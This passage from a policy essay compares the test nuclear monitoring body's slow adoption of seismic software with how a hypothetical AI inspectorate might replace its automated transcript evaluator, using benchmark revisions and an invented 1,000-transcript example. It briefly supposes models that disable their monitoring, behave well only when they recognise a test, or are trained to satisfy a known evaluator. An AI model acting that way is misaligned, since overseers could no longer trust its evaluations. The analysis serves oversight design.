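| LocOO3D | United States (Sandia) | Validation began in 2025 | Off-line test |
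| Cross-correlation tools | IDC | Start date unclear | In development |
| NET-VISA | Berkeley group and IDC | 16 years | Accepted as analysts' starting point |

NORSAR's work somewhat supports the idea that changes to the products states receive take longer. Kværna's 2011 work on GA could have altered the event lists, but by most accounts GA received only minor changes. His later threshold display did not change those lists and was in use three years after the prototype. Improving GA was also technically harder, so the comparison is far from perfect.

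The other cases fit this pattern less well. The analysts' interface and the cross-correlation tools do not change how events are formed, yet neither was in operation in 2025. DTK-GPMCC can change the automatic lists, but it went into operation. A change's effect on states' products therefore does not predict how long the whole process takes. It may determine how closely states review the change, since NET-VISA is the only program here for which CTBTO's 2025 report records a WGB decision.

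Knowing that a member state supplied the software helps even less in predicting its acceptance. Member states contributed both the threshold display, which was adopted quickly, and the analysts' interface, which was adopted slowly. PEDAL, Sandia's proposed replacement for GA, also came from a national laboratory, but the IDC kept GA. A donor can pay for development and provide people who know the software, but the IDC still has to adapt and test it.

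Breitenfellner and colleagues cite a treaty requirement that the IDC integrate algorithms supplied by member states and issue the results as products of the state concerned. A state could then get its own list of events from the IDC's system without persuading every other state to adopt its algorithm for the common bulletin.

The pace is better explained by how much engineering each project needed and whether there was a clear way to test it. NORSAR's display needed little new processing, and the IDC could compare it directly with the old maps. The analysts' interface is easy to check in principle but very large. NET-VISA needed years of development, and there was no complete reference to measure it against. This explanation is tentative because there are so few cases, and abandoned proposals are probably missing because they leave less of a public record.

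## What follows for an inspectorate that updates its AI evaluation tools?

A hypothetical international inspectorate tests AI models on behalf of states. It gives each model tasks, stores a transcript of everything the model did, and uses an automated evaluator to flag transcripts that seem to show a violation, such as leaking a password. Human reviewers read the flagged transcripts and rarely see the rest. The evaluator is much like GA at the IDC, because reviewers can dismiss its false alarms but seldom learn what it missed. The inspectorate now wants to replace this evaluator with a better one.

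No such inspectorate exists. The closest equivalent is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which nine countries and the European Union set up in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. It has published guidance for evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), and its members run joint tests, but it does not inspect models for states.

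The joint tests already show how much the results depend on the tools. In the pilot, members documented their methods and discussed how the differences affected the results, according to NIST, the American standards institute. They also ran the model on two testing platforms to help them discuss how such tools could work together better. The network published the results of its third exercise in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how two language models judged whether AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) had behaved safely. Human annotators then judged the same transcripts in nine languages. One model disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Both were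 usually more lenient than the humans. Swapping one judge for the other could therefore have changed the same agent's results.

Using the same judge is not enough to make results comparable either. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the Singaporean and Korean institutes used the same scenarios, agents and judge but built their testing software separately. On the six scenarios from Singapore, one agent did the task fully correctly in 58 percent of Singapore's runs, the best of the three agents, but in only 35 percent of Korea's, the worst of the three. Its safety results were almost identical, at 100 and 98 percent.

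### Three revisions in 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, in terms of how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) estimates it by fitting a curve to a model's results on about 230 tasks:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, the software mistakenly penalized large values of β, which made every curve too shallow.

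Suppose a model succeeds at 80 percent of two-hour tasks. The curve reaches 50 percent at 8 hours if the slope, β, is 1, and at 11.3 hours if β is 0.8. The suite has few tasks long enough to show where the strongest models start to fail, so their horizons depend heavily on the slope. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and changed earlier models' horizons less.

METR found that other reasonable choices can matter more. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15 percent of the suite, reduces the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7. Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved reduces it to 9, even though this improves the model's record. The results of such choices generally stay within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in both directions. The correction was therefore small compared with the existing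 uncertainty, but a state that saw only the two headline figures might think the models had got worse.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, had to correct FrontierMath, its test made up of very hard mathematics problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* shows that the revision of 12 June 2026 corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, which together make up 42 percent of the set. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar.

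The size of the rise is uncertain. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing company's blog post, says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from about 35 to 72.5 percent on the hardest tier. Epoch corrected 12 of that tier's 50 problems and removed seven. Even if GPT-5.5 gained credit for all 12, its score would have risen from 17 or 18 out of 50 to about 30 out of 43, or roughly 69 percent. Either something else changed, such as the test settings, or the published figures are slightly off. Epoch has kept the old version available, so others can investigate the discrepancy.

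ARC Prize, which runs a set of unfamiliar puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, scored the same model with two different harnesses, without correcting anything. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can remember between moves. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter.

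Those two figures also come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 98.6 percent with the Provider Adapter. Two settings lower, it scored 54.8 and 99.9 percent, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. An inspectorate worried about dangerous abilities would mainly need the Provider Adapter score.

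ARC Prize labels both scores, but news coverage soon dropped the labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent.

OpenAI had argued for the features in the second harness before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that they raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI's criticism of the official harness was reasonable, since that harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. But a company has an interest in which tool is used to test its models, so an inspectorate should listen to such criticism and have someone outside the company check it.

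### A procedure based on the IDC's practice

The IDC's experience with NET-VISA suggests seven steps for replacing the evaluator:

1. Name the body that approves the change and the exact version it approves. WGB's 2025 decision left it unclear whether later versions of NET-VISA would need approval.
2. Decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss before anyone sees the results. The IDC used ten.
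3. Collect reference cases without using the old evaluator, as seismologists did for the 292 ground-truth events.
4. Run both evaluators on the same stored transcripts.
5. Record which evaluator or person first raised each finding, as the IDC does with event identifiers.
6. Keep the approved version fixed for a whole reporting period, as the IDC plans to do with NET-VISA's long-term priors.
7. Let states rerun the evaluator, as NDC in a Box allows them to do with NET-VISA.

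Step 4 requires stored transcripts because a model, unlike an earthquake, may react to being tested. Seah and colleagues found agents that seemed aware of being in a simulation, and NAAIMES warns that a model may notice a test without mentioning it. If the inspectorate ran the model afresh for each evaluator, it could not separate changes in the model's behaviour from differences between the evaluators. Stored transcripts solve that problem, but they don't solve the larger problem that both evaluators could correctly clear a transcript in which the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

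### An example with 1,000 transcripts

Suppose the inspectorate draws 1,000 stored transcripts at random, excluding any it used to develop the new evaluator. Two human reviewers read each one in full without seeing either evaluator's verdict, and they agree that 100 contain a violation. The figures here are invented.

| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts flagged | 130 | 200 |
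| Violations found | 70 | 85 |
| Violations missed | 30 | 15 |
| False alarms | 60 | 115 |
| Overlap with the reviewers | 70% | 85% |
| Inconsistency | 46% | 58% |
| Misses plus one-tenth of false alarms | 36 | 26.5 |

The new evaluator has the lower total under the ten-to-one rule. It makes 15 fewer misses and 55 more false alarms, so its total would be higher if a miss counted for less than 3.7 false alarms. After seeing the table, staff who had spent years on the new evaluator could argue for a ratio of ten, and a state whose companies feared false accusations could argue for three. If the inspectorate had set the ratio beforehand, neither could choose it to suit the result. NAAIMES recommends the same precaution, called preregistration, for evaluations in general.

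The totals also don't show which violations each evaluator found. Suppose both found 62, the old one alone found another 8, the new one alone found another 23, and both missed 7. If the two were equally good, a split as uneven as 23 to 8 would occur in only about one in a hundred such comparisons. The new one is therefore very probably better overall, but switching to it would mean missing eight violations that the inspectorate now catches.

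Three of those eight might be attempts by a model to switch off its monitoring. If the whole sample contains only six such attempts, and the old evaluator found five and the new one two, the numbers are too small to prove anything. They are still worrying, just as a small nuclear explosion mattered more to the IDC than hundreds of earthquakes. The inspectorate could write more transcripts with known violations of this kind and mix them with real ones, much as Kushida and Le Bras inserted artificial detections into IDC data. It should not use the new evaluator's own language model to write them, because that model might more easily recognise violations written in its own style.

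Keeping the old evaluator alongside the new one would recover the eight violations. If the two evaluators share 40 false alarms, together they flag 228 transcripts and find 93 violations. Their total under the ten-to-one rule is 20.5, better than the new evaluator's 26.5. Reviewers would read 28 more transcripts than with the new evaluator alone.

With a less complete reference, the comparison could have favored the old evaluator. Suppose reviewers had read only the 130 transcripts the old evaluator flagged and a random tenth of the other 870. They would have found the old evaluator's 70 violations and about three of the 30 it missed. The new evaluator would have caught about 64 of these 73, so it would have scored 88 percent and the old one 96 percent, even though the new one is better. At the IDC, the same bias probably narrowed NET-VISA's lead without reversing it.

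Full human review is also imperfect. Seah and colleagues report that annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a transcript showed harm. In unclear cases, some chose a verdict, while others more readily marked the transcript as impossible to assess. The inspectorate should therefore publish how often its two reviewers initially disagreed. If they had disagreed on 50 of the 1,000 transcripts, the new evaluator's lead of 15 violations could depend on how they settled those cases.

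### Fixing the version and letting states rerun it

In the example, the old evaluator flags 13 percent of the transcripts and the new one 20 percent. If the inspectorate published only the new figure, an unchanged model would appear to have about half again as many flagged transcripts as before. The inspectorate could avoid this by rescoring earlier transcripts with the new evaluator, or by publishing both figures for at least one reporting period. Similarly, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the results from its original set of tasks next to those from the current, larger set, and links to the analysis code and raw data.

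An evaluator that uses a company's language model as its judge is hard to keep fixed. According to NAAIMES, the company may change the model's configuration, and answers can vary even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The inspectorate could avoid unannounced changes by running its own copy of the judge, but only if the developer provides the model, and that could mean using a weaker judge. In the third joint exercise, the smaller judge, which anyone could download, disagreed with humans more often than the larger one, which its developer kept closed.

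Reruns carry a risk that the IDC does not face in the same way, because developers can train their models on test tasks once these circulate. Letting states see everything could therefore ruin the test. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the Canadian institute recommends openness about aims and methods but "selective disclosure" of sensitive test material. As a compromise, the inspectorate could give states the evaluator's code and a set of public transcripts, and let their experts rerun the secret material on the inspectorate's computers. But a developer who obtained the code could still train a model to satisfy that particular evaluator.

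States should first rerun the inspectorate's own software. If they build their own version, as Singapore and Korea did, they will probably get somewhat different figures even if nobody has made a mistake. An independent version is still useful as a second check, because it can show which conclusions depend on details of the software.

### The problem of speed

An AI inspectorate cannot take sixteen years to replace an evaluator. In January, METR estimated that time horizons had risen about sixfold in nine months (METR 2026). At that rate, they more than triple in six months, roughly the time between two WGB sessions. METR also announced in January that it had enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks (METR 2026), but in its February progress report it already described the larger suite as "nearly saturated" (METR 2026).

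However, comparing GA and NET-VISA took only about a year and a half of the sixteen years: the three-month run in 2012, the thirteen months of live figures and the eight-week test of long-term priors. An AI inspectorate could be faster, because it does not have to wait for earthquakes and could run a new evaluator on thousands of stored transcripts within days. Human review would take longest. Having two people each spend half an hour on each of the 1,000 transcripts would take 1,000 hours, about a month's work for six people.

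Getting states to agree could take much longer. Until they do, the inspectorate could use the new evaluator as a supplement once a first comparison has gone well, as the IDC did with NET-VISA. Reviewers would read the additional transcripts it flagged, while the official figures still came from the old evaluator. A delay in approval would then mainly mean extra work for reviewers rather than missed violations.

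A supplement does not help if the tasks themselves have become too easy. The inspectorate would then need new tasks, which also affect its results. States would therefore have to agree in advance on how the inspectorate may change the test, because a test approved once and left fixed for years would not work.

### Standing approval or full review?

States could give standing approval for minor updates and review only major ones, but deciding which updates are minor is difficult. NAAIMES recommends version numbers that distinguish significant design changes from smaller adjustments and bug fixes. These help with tracing results, but a bug fix can have large effects. METR's correction, for example, was a bug fix that lowered some horizons by a fifth.

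Classifying updates by their effect would be safer. The inspectorate might treat an update as minor if it changes the verdict on at most 10 of the 1,000 reference transcripts and on none of the planted serious violations. The new evaluator in the example changes 126 verdicts, 31 on real violations and 95 on harmless transcripts, so it would need a full review.

The main argument for standing approval is that the inspectorate could correct a known error immediately instead of publishing wrong results until the next meeting. The few states with enough experts could also concentrate on the changes that matter most. But the inspectorate's staff would control more of the method, and ten small updates that each change 10 verdicts could together change as many as 100. The inspectorate should therefore compare every update with the last version that states reviewed, not just with the previous version.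 Some states might still object, as experts did to NET-VISA's weekly retraining.

Full review makes the results harder to dispute, because a government can hardly reject a method that its own experts examined and accepted. It can also improve the tool. The experts' worries about retraining, for example, led to long-term priors. But full review is slow, and if the states decide by consensus, a single state can block a change, perhaps to protect a domestic developer whose models look worse under the new evaluator.

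Standing approval seems better for updates below the limit, if the inspectorate reports each one to states with results from before and after the update. Larger changes should get a full review with a deadline, perhaps six months. If states have not agreed by then, the new evaluator could continue as a supplement, and the inspectorate could publish its findings separately. A state would then gain less by stalling, because the findings would come out anyway. But two sets of figures would be in circulation, and the coverage of Astra's scores suggests that people would soon compare the wrong ones.
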